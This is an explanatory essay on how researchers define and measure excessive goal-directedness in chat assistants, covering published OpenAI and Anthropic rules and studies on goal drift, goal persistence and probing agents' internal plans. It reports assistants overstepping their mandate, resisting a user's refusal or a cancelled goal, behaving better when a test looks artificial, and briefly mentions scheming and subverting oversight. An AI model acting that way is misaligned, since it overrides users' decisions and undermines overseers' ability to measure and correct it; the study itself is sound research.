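# Excessive Goal-Directedness in Chat Assistants: How It Is Measured and Whether It Generalises

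## What excessive goal-directedness means in a chat assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to hold conversations and carry out requests. Goal-directedness is a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a goal. An assistant needs some goal-directedness to be useful, but it becomes excessive when the assistant pursues an aim beyond what the user asked for, agreed to or would reasonably expect. No standard benchmark covers all of this behaviour, and most studies measure only one part of it, so the parts need separate names.

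Suppose a user pastes in a 200-word email to a possible client and asks for a shorter version. The assistant returns a good 70-word version, then adds a nine-step outreach plan with a list of similar firms to approach, a schedule of follow-up messages and a spreadsheet for tracking replies. The user says they only need the email and asks for a less formal closing line. The assistant rewrites the line, says it would also suit the message in step four of the plan, and offers to draft that message.

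The nine steps are an unrequested plan, which is a multi-step programme offered in reply to a request that did not call for one. The offer to draft the next message is conversational steering, in which the assistant proposes where the conversation should go next. Bringing the plan back after the user had turned it down is goal persistence, which means continuing to pursue an aim after an obstacle, a change of subject or a refusal.

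These behaviours often occur together, but they don't have to. An assistant can write out a plan once and never return to it. Very mild steering is common without a plan. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 16, 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that cut down on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The behaviours also need different tests. A tester can spot an unrequested plan in a single reply, and can usually spot steering in the reply's last sentence or two. Persistence appears only after something gets in the way of the aim, so a test with one question and one answer will usually miss it.

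None of this behaviour is wrong in itself. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, gives the example of an algebra tutor (OpenAI, 2025). The business that runs the tutoring app has told the assistant to offer hints and never the full solution. A student then tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the assistant to reply with another hint. The assistant is then persisting with a goal despite a user's objection, which is correct because the business set that goal. In another example, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors back to the shop's own products.

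These cases differ from the email in their mandate, which is what a request authorises, whether stated or reasonably implied, including permissions given earlier in the conversation. Part of the mandate can come from the business that deploys the assistant, which OpenAI calls a developer and Anthropic an operator. The business normally writes its instructions into a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation and that users typically don't see. Whether the behaviour in a transcript is excessive can therefore depend on instructions that the transcript doesn't include.

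### Choosing a standard

An assistant is excessively goal-directed when it pursues a goal further than it should, so any measurement needs a standard for how far is right. That standard could be the literal request, what a reasonable user would expect, or the rules that developers publish.

The literal request is the easiest standard to apply. Two people scoring the email exchange against it would readily agree that a nine-step plan goes beyond a request for a shorter email. But under this standard, a lot of good help would also count as excessive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may well want several. OpenAI points out that some users make no request at all and just paste in an error message, hoping for an explanation. Any reply to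 them would be excessive by the literal standard.

Both cases can be judged by what a reasonable user would expect. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Anthropic wants its models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and its example of too liberal a reading is making substantive changes to an essay's content when the user asked for better flow. Someone who wanted a shorter email would probably welcome a one-line warning that the short version left out the meeting date, but few would expect the assistant to keep pressing the point.

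Borderline cases are hard to judge because reasonable people differ, and someone who sells software for a living might be glad of the nine steps. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, an essay by a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, adds that people who assign tasks to AI often don't have fully specified goals and are open to many ways of doing the task. If so, there is a wide range of behaviour that nobody requested and nobody minds, and scorers will disagree about where it ends. A user's refusal narrows that range a great deal, because scorers no longer have to guess whether the user wants the plan.

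Published rules have fixed wording and a date, and they cover conflicts between users and businesses that the other standards leave open. But each company writes the rules for its own models, and the rules differ between companies and change over time. A breach also shows only that a model departed from its maker's intentions, not necessarily that a user got more than they wanted. Such departures are to be expected, since OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The most workable standard is probably what a reasonable user would expect given the mandate, with the published rules as evidence of what a company has told people to expect.

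### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI introduced several of its rules on this subject in an update on September 12, 2025, which it said reflected its models' move beyond chat into uses where they act on the world. The rules are in the October 2025 edition, and OpenAI mentions no change to them in its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. Releasebot's aggregator page, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists a further update dated October 29, 2026, so the exact wording may have changed since.

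The passage closest to the email case concerns the letter and spirit of instructions. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider a user's long-term goals, but never to pursue goals on its own "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a peer, for example, the assistant may suggest ways to approach the peer but may not message the peer itself. On this reading, a nine-step plan might be acceptable the first time it appears, because it is only text and suggests actions rather than taking them. Another passage counts against the plan, because it tells the assistant to minimise side effects and notes that even generating text may use up the user's time and money.

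A section called "No other objectives" deals with aims of the model's own. It sits at the level that neither businesses nor users can override. The assistant may pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it, and OpenAI names some that it must not adopt:

- revenue or upselling for OpenAI or other providers of language models
- self-preservation, evading shutdown, or the accumulation of computing power, data or credentials
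- enforcement of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing

In the worked example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading for quick coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and notes that the free one may well be enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the section as a public commitment about the company's intentions, which are to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue.

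The strictest rules concern agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by editing files or sending email. OpenAI requires the user and assistant to share an understanding of the task's scope, including which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, an assistant asked to book a business trip to London first lists its assumptions, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and waits for approval. It must ask before going beyond the agreed scope, even if doing so would seem to benefit the user. OpenAI wrote these rules for complex tasks that involve real-world actions, so applying them to plain chat stretches their intended use.

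In its constitution, published on January 21, 2026, Anthropic relies less on rules and generally prefers to cultivate judgement. It asks Claude to weigh the user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, unstated standards, and the user's autonomy and wellbeing. One of its examples applies to the email. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Adding a sentence that the user might want to plan some follow-ups would be like pointing out a bug, whereas writing the plan is closer to fixing one. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

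Under either document, it is debatable whether the assistant should have raised the plan the first time, but there is little doubt that it should not have raised it again after the user rejected it. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level, and the assistant may push back but should respect the user's final decision. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion by appealing to the user's autonomy. Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way. However, OpenAI also tells its models that when they can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, they should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. A study therefore has a weaker case for counting persistence as excessive after a mere change of subject than after an explicit no.

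### Verbosity, sycophancy, clarifying questions and scheming

Verbosity is the easiest thing to mistake for excessive goal-directedness, especially when responses are scored by length. An assistant that shortened the email and then wrote 300 words explaining every cut would be verbose but still working on the email. "Shall I find ten more firms to send this to?" is only ten words long but introduces a new aim. OpenAI has addressed the two problems separately. The March 2026 update dealt with teaser phrasing, and a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant aimed to reduce overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

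Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A purely sycophantic assistant would have dropped the outreach plan as soon as the user declined it, so sycophancy discourages the persistence that excessive goal-directedness produces. Both can still appear in the same reply, as when an assistant calls the email brilliant and says it deserves a proper campaign. Training against sycophancy might also make some kinds of persistence more likely if it teaches a model to hold its position under pressure. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to measure both tendencies.

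Clarifying questions and steering both determine what the user will talk about next, but the answer to a clarifying question changes the reply to the original request. The answer to "Does the client already know you?" affects how to shorten the email, while the answer to "Would you like to reach more clients?" doesn't. Anthropic asks for clarifying questions in cases of genuine ambiguity, and OpenAI wants its models to avoid trivial ones but to check before taking potentially costly actions.

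Scheming, a much more serious problem, is the covert pursuit of an aim that the user does not share. Evidence for it has to show both that the model concealed its aim and that the user does not share it. The email assistant shows neither, since it stated its plan openly and the user may well want more clients, so its clumsy, repeated offer is weak evidence of hidden aims. Its fault is closer to overeagerness, in which a model takes surprising actions beyond its mandate while trying to achieve the user's own goal. Researchers have studied overeagerness mostly in coding agents.

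### How much initiative is right

Kenneth Li argued in The Gradient in 2024, in *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots*, that chatbots have too little purpose. By purposeful dialogue he means a conversation over several rounds that centres on a goal, such as planning a trip, where stating every preference at the outset would take too much effort. He and his colleagues gave pairs of models separate system prompts and had them talk to each other at length. At every round they branched off to ask a question that checked whether a model was still following its prompt. Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k drifted from their prompts within about 1,600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Li partly blamed standard training from human feedback, which in its original form rewards one reply at a time and so doesn't teach planning across a conversation. To address this, his group used trial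 and reward to train a small planner that nudges the model's reply in each round towards a goal.

Those models are long out of date, and their drift is poor evidence about the assistants of 2026. Li's argument doesn't depend on them, but it mostly concerns a different problem. He wants assistants to keep to the purpose they are assigned, whereas the email assistant supplied its own. A single model could both lose an assigned purpose and invent another. Li's remedy might make the second problem worse, because training that rewards reaching a goal over many rounds can also reward working around a refusal. He acknowledges that his technique is open to misuse and recommends more research on multi-round conversation as a route of attack. He also suggests basing rewards on signs such as a customer buying the product from a sales assistant. That would train the model to pursue the seller's aim,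 which the customer may not share.

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* makes a different case for initiative. It argues that AI systems should not merely refuse harmful requests but also have "proactive prosocial drives", which are dispositions to take actions that benefit people other than the user, even if this makes the AI slightly less helpful. Its human examples include a city planner who raises flood risk unasked and a financial adviser who mentions the option of leaving money to charity in a will. The essay argues that as AI systems take on more decisions, many small nudges like these could add up to enormous benefits.

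The objection from autonomy is that users did not ask for a social drive and that somebody else chooses its direction. OpenAI makes a related point about obedience, saying that if it trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. Anthropic is more open to initiative but treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay goes further and says that no social drive is uncontroversial.

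Forethought replies that companies should instil only drives that almost everyone would accept, which rules out nudging people either way on abortion, and should publish what they have instilled. It proposes basing the choice of drives on collective preference. Users might well favour gentle steering that benefits everyone if they were asked how models should behave in all conversations, not only their own. Forethought's other essay adds that someone who asks an AI how to vote rarely has a worked-out method of reflection for the AI to follow, and would be happy with many kinds of answer. If that is right, respecting the user's instructions doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because the instructions leave several answers open.

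This seems a fair answer to the claim that assistants should never volunteer anything. But the essay doesn't support raising a matter again after the user has said no, since Forethought's examples are mostly single, timely remarks and it wants these drives to rank below steerability. The remaining disagreement is about whether an assistant should make the first offer unprompted.

Another objection concerns safety. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reported that a number of acquaintances prefer models that just obey orders, because a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human oversight for the greater good. Forethought partly agrees. It recommends habits and rules of thumb over goals, triggers that depend on context, and less training of these drives over long horizons, and it admits that these precautions give up part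 of the benefit. It also concedes that deliberately training models to nudge people would make measurement harder, because a researcher who saw a model nudge someone could no longer be sure whether the behaviour was a fault or intended. Keeping the drives narrow and publishing them would help, since researchers could check the behaviour against the list.

### How companies train assistants and how researchers test them

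To build a chat assistant, companies first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. According to Li in The Gradient, the model learns from this to imitate a range of internet personas. A persona is the set of character traits that a model displays, by default or after prompting or training. Companies then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, and this narrows the range. There are three kinds of fine-tuning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In training on preference comparisons, people or other models pick the better of two replies, and the model shifts towards the preferred sort. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a score rewards or penalises them. Companies often combine these, for instance by using human preferences to build the score. The model could pick up the habit of adding plans from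 example replies that contain plans, from raters who like replies that look thorough, or from a score that rewards finished projects.

Such a habit generalises if it appears in situations that were not in the training data. Anthropic currently understands that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model sees itself. For example, the company worries that a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even where this doesn't serve the person, could teach a model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The deployment context, the setting in which a model runs, can change between training and use. Plain chat, a chat product with a system prompt and an agent with tools are different contexts, and a result from one doesn't automatically hold in another.

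Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts against a written rubric. To apply the reasonable-user standard, the judge still has to guess what the person expected, and a vague rubric leaves it more to guess. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort scores. A model that held back its outreach plans whenever a conversation looked artificial would score well but still annoy people in ordinary use. OpenAI instructs its models to act as if the side effects of their actions were real, even when they are probably in a simulation or an evaluation. One reason it gives is that safety measurements depend on this.

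## Formal definitions and laboratory tests of goal pursuit

To judge whether a chat assistant pursued a goal excessively, a scorer has to work out what the user wanted. Laboratory studies mostly avoid this problem by giving the model a goal, such as building the tallest possible tower, and scoring how well the model pursues it. This allows exact definitions and tightly controlled tests. But the models act in small simulated worlds, so the results are evidence about simple agents, not chat. The studies also mostly look for models that do too little.

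### Comparing performance with ability

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. Their score for goal-directedness (GD) is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{capable}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

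The return $R$ is the total reward from a task, averaged over many attempts. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of an agent that chooses its actions at random, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the best return possible for an agent with the model's abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15.0 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17.0 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. Its GD is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow. Scores above 1 are possible in theory, but Everitt and colleagues would take one as a sign that the testers had misjudged the model's abilities.

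Most of the method is devoted to estimating the 17.0 cm. Everitt and colleagues split the task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. In their simulated blocks world, each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well a model can measure, they ask it only to estimate one block's height, and they record its errors over many runs. They then simulate a builder that makes similar errors on every block and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. The average height over 10,000 simulated towers is their estimate of what the model could achieve.

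In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks of unknown height. In the cognitive-effort task, it knows the heights and has to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The plan-and-execute task also requires it to build those towers move by move, while a fifth of its moves go wrong at random and a fifth of the environment's replies include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A combined task adds unknown heights to the plan-and-execute task. Each task had versions with three, four and five blocks.

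The study tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the gap was too small for Everitt and colleagues to be certain of it.

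Models most often failed by taking too few measurements. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them. Transcript length did not fully explain the worse performance on the full task, although models often do worse as text builds up. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task.

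The falling tower test comes closest of these to measuring goal persistence. The model starts stacking 15 blocks, the tower collapses at a preset height, and the model can then rebuild or stop. In one published transcript, an older version of GPT-4 attributed a collapse at five blocks to wind and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was determined to finish, started again and placed all 15. Outside the Gemini family, models more inclined to rebuild also had higher GD scores on the main tasks. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. This suggests that GD measures a fairly stable property of a model, at least within the blocks world.

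Prompts changed the results only somewhat. In one version of the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues added "Really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's system prompt. In another, they told the model that its answer didn't matter. The first prompt raised performance and the second lowered it, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model performed far below what its abilities allowed.

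Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and several of the models dated from 2024. They left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether current assistants use their abilities fully. The scores also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to keep its answers short, and such a model would take fewer measurements because it was pursuing that aim instead. The GD score would record this as a lack of goal-directedness and would not identify the other aim.

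### Goals as predictions of behaviour

Another way to define goal-directedness starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it is reasonable to treat a system as having goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

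$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid x_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and $U$ is the goal under test. $D$ runs over the agent's decisions, $x_D$ is the information it has at each one, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains imaginary agents that pursue $U$ with every possible degree of success. Each behaves as randomly as it can while achieving its degree of success, so the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal. The formula takes the accuracy of the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one and subtracts the accuracy of a uniform guess.

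MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average log score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse.

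MEG does not account for ability. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time would have a MEG of 0.19 whether it was half-hearted or had poor eyesight. If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's GD would be 0.6 if it could have found the cheese every time, and 1 if 80% was the best it could do. Everitt, who worked on both papers, and his later co-authors criticise earlier measures for this reason, arguing that task performance arguably reveals more about capability than about goal-directedness.

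However, MEG has an advantage for studying excess because the tester doesn't have to know the goal. The tester can search a family of goals and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. They tried the search in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easier target gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score from the search stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted that very well. In effect, the search found a more specific aim than the designers had set.

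MEG would be difficult to apply to an assistant. The tester has to choose what to measure, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something the tester did not include. In the email example, the tester would need to record something like whether the user launches an outreach campaign. Scoring the assistant on its own text wouldn't help, because any agent that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MEG also requires the tester to run different policies in the same environment, so stored chat logs are not enough, and it may take too much computation for large problems.

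Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a definition that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy looks like one that is close to optimal for some sparse reward, meaning a reward that depends on only a few of the possible situations. An agent usually has to plan several steps ahead to collect a sparse reward, so a policy that does this well is unlikely to have arisen by chance. They generate one group of policies by drawing sparse rewards at random and finding a near-optimal policy for each, and a comparison group by drawing policies at random or by optimising ordinary, dense rewards. Goal-directedness is then a likelihood ratio:

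$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse rewards})}{P(\pi \mid \text{comparison group})}$$

When the groups are the same size, $G$ can be calculated using a classifier trained to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a 90% chance of belonging to the sparse group, $G$ is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Xu and Rivera first tried their goal-directedness classifier on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They computed the best policy for half of the worlds and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies it rated as more goal-directed did so less often and kept more states within reach, which earlier theoretical work had linked to power-seeking.

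They then tested an analogue in the language model LLaMA-2-7B by fine-tuning copies of it on maths problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that used the copies' internal activations also worked on copies fine-tuned on a different maths dataset. It ranked the one-token copies as sparsest, then the ten-token copies, then the ordinary ones. This shows that the amount of feedback has a detectable effect on the model's activations. But feedback on few tokens is very different from a distant goal that an agent has to plan for, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier would detect strong goals in a model. Even a classifier that could do so would not identify who chose the goal, because $G$ contains no information about that.

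### Keeping to a goal and letting go of one

Most of the tests above are short. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Their agents manage a stock portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and the system prompt tells them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invest in. The stocks fall into two groups, so an agent can serve one goal only at the expense of the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent receives news articles and emails that favour the competing goal, along with distracting technical questions. No message directly tells it to switch goals, but if it does, it also sees articles praising the change.

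The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per setting. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. Messages that appealed to the models' training to be helpful, for instance by describing the needs of pension funds, were more effective at causing drift than blunt demands.

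Another version of the experiment comes closer to testing excessive goal pursuit. The agent has to pursue profits for a while as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a certain size. It can fail by continuing to buy profitable but polluting stocks, or by not selling the ones it already has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Across the models, failing to sell polluting stocks was more common than buying them.

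An agent that keeps its polluting stocks is still pursuing a goal that no longer applies, much as the email assistant does when it returns to a plan the user rejected. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered the transcript of the profit phase. Replacing the phase with one long message of repeated filler produced little drift in most cases, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. But when they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, models drifted more as the number of these replies increased. Arike and colleagues conclude that models tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier turns, though they call the evidence suggestive, and most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, an assistant could keep bringing up an old plan because the conversation is full of it, even without a strong goal of carrying it out.

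These four models are old, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later ones. But *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with a stronger prompt and ten runs per setting. All the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

The models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues gave each model the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal, then had it continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a transcript with a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others put new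 money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so it depends heavily on the setting.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would give up a goal. After the models had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode consistently persisted with the cancelled profit goal, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. But the researchers made the change silently, by editing the start of a long transcript full of the old goal, whereas a user who rejects a plan normally says so. A model that missed the edit might still respect an explicit refusal.

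In another test, the system prompt set the profit goal and a user message immediately after it asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The GPT models therefore score better on drift, and their behaviour probably is better if the business deploying the agent is entitled to set the goal. If the assistant had come up with the goal itself, the same persistence would be excessive. Menon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

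### Looking for goals inside the model

An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be trying but mistaken about where it is. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish these cases. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore compared what an agent did with what they could read from its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

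Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent that had to move through a grid to a goal square. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. They used five grid sizes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% in mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on incidental features of the layout.

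Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes in those runs, and 75% of those mistakes were moves towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

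Collecting the useless key is the closest the agent comes in these experiments to pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Alternatively, the model may have collected the key as a precaution because the prompt explained what keys and doors were. An assistant that adds an outreach plan to an email might be doing something similar, if client emails often appear as part of a campaign in its training text. But the researchers noticed the agent's attraction to the key only because they had put it there and counted how often the agent picked it up.

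Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internal picture of the grid using probes, small classifiers trained to predict something specific from a model's activations. Their best probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares as wall, open space, agent or goal. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best on the map decoded by the probe. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on this map. Among the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid and not from failing to pursue the goal.

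That last figure needs some caution. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes would match an imprecise map by chance. Overall, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the single most likely decoded map. The fit to the decoded maps improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and goal, but that also gives each move more chances to count as optimal.

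Other probes tested whether the agent's activations encoded plans. A probe predicted the agent's next move 66.5% of the time from activations just before the agent acted, and 41.5% of the time from activations before it began to reason, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations held more information about sequences of five or more moves, but the probe still got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases; guessing would do so in about 0.1%. The activations therefore seem to encode a rough plan for several moves before the agent reasons, and mainly the next move by the time it acts.

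In principle, probes like these could show whether an assistant is already planning its follow-up offer while it shortens the email, but for now the method has serious limits. A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, so it too could miss an unexpected aim. The evidence that the model uses the information probes detect is also thin, because altering the activations changed the agent's choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once.

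### Why a high score is not excess

A perfect GD score means that a model did as well as it could at the task, not that it went too far. Suppose two assistants shorten the client email equally well, but one also adds the nine-step plan. If the reward is the quality of the short email, both get the same score. If the reward is the number of new clients, the plan might raise the score. The score doesn't show in either case that the user got something they hadn't asked for.

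The falling-tower test of persistence has the same problem. In the original test, the model may rebuild or stop, so rebuilding is a sign of commitment. If the message after the collapse said that the user no longer wanted the tower, a model that rebuilt it to the same height would get the same score despite ignoring the user's wishes. Measurements raise a similar problem because they are free in the blocks world. If each one cost the user five dollars, a model that took 200 of them to gain a millimetre would be very goal-directed, but it would waste the user's money.

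Everitt and colleagues come close to treating excess as the top end of goal-directedness. They describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems using unethical or unsafe means in pursuit of longer-term goals. They also note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, so that it is good to make money but not by fraud. Models with high GD scores plausibly overstep more often, but testing this would require measuring overstepping separately from goal-directedness. The blocks-world tasks can't measure overstepping because none of them offers a forbidden way to do better.

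GD does not account for what the user has allowed the model to do. In the tower example, suppose the user had asked the model to leave the tallest block alone, and that 17.0 cm is the best the model could do without it. If the model uses the block anyway and builds 18.5 cm, its GD is (18.5 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 1.75. If $R_{\text{capable}}$ is calculated from permitted actions only, a score above 1 can mean that the model broke the rules, not only that the testers underestimated its ability. This would detect overreach that improves the result, but it would still miss the outreach plan, which does not improve the short email.

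To catch that, the measure also needs a cost for each step outside the mandate, whether or not the step helps with the task. A simple version is

$$\text{Excess} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} c(a_t, M_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is what the assistant does at turn $t$, $M_t$ is the mandate at that point, and $c$ is zero for anything the mandate covers. The mandate needs the subscript because it changes during a conversation. With invented costs, the email exchange might come out like this:

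| What the assistant does | Within the mandate? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the email | Yes | 0 |
| Adds a nine-step outreach plan | Doubtful | 1 |
| Rewrites the closing line | Yes | 0 |
| Brings the plan up again after the user declines it | No | 2 |
| Offers to draft the message in step four | No | 2 |

The total is 5. If the user had begun by asking for help with finding clients, the plan itself would add nothing and the total would be 4. The assistant's text and its GD could be identical in both cases.

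Reporting excess and goal-directedness as separate scores is better than subtracting excess from goal-directedness. If the penalty for using the forbidden block were equivalent to 1 cm of height, the 18.5 cm tower would still score higher than the 17.0 cm tower built without it, and a model trained on the combined score would learn to use the block. Excess alone is also a poor training target, because an assistant that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result.

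MEG could help testers check for aims they didn't assign, though they would have to think of each aim first. The testers could vary whether the user welcomes, ignores or rejects the plan, and measure how well the assistant's replies fit the hypothesis that it is trying to get the plan adopted. A high score for an aim outside the mandate would be better evidence of a real aim than one stray suggestion, which could just be habit.

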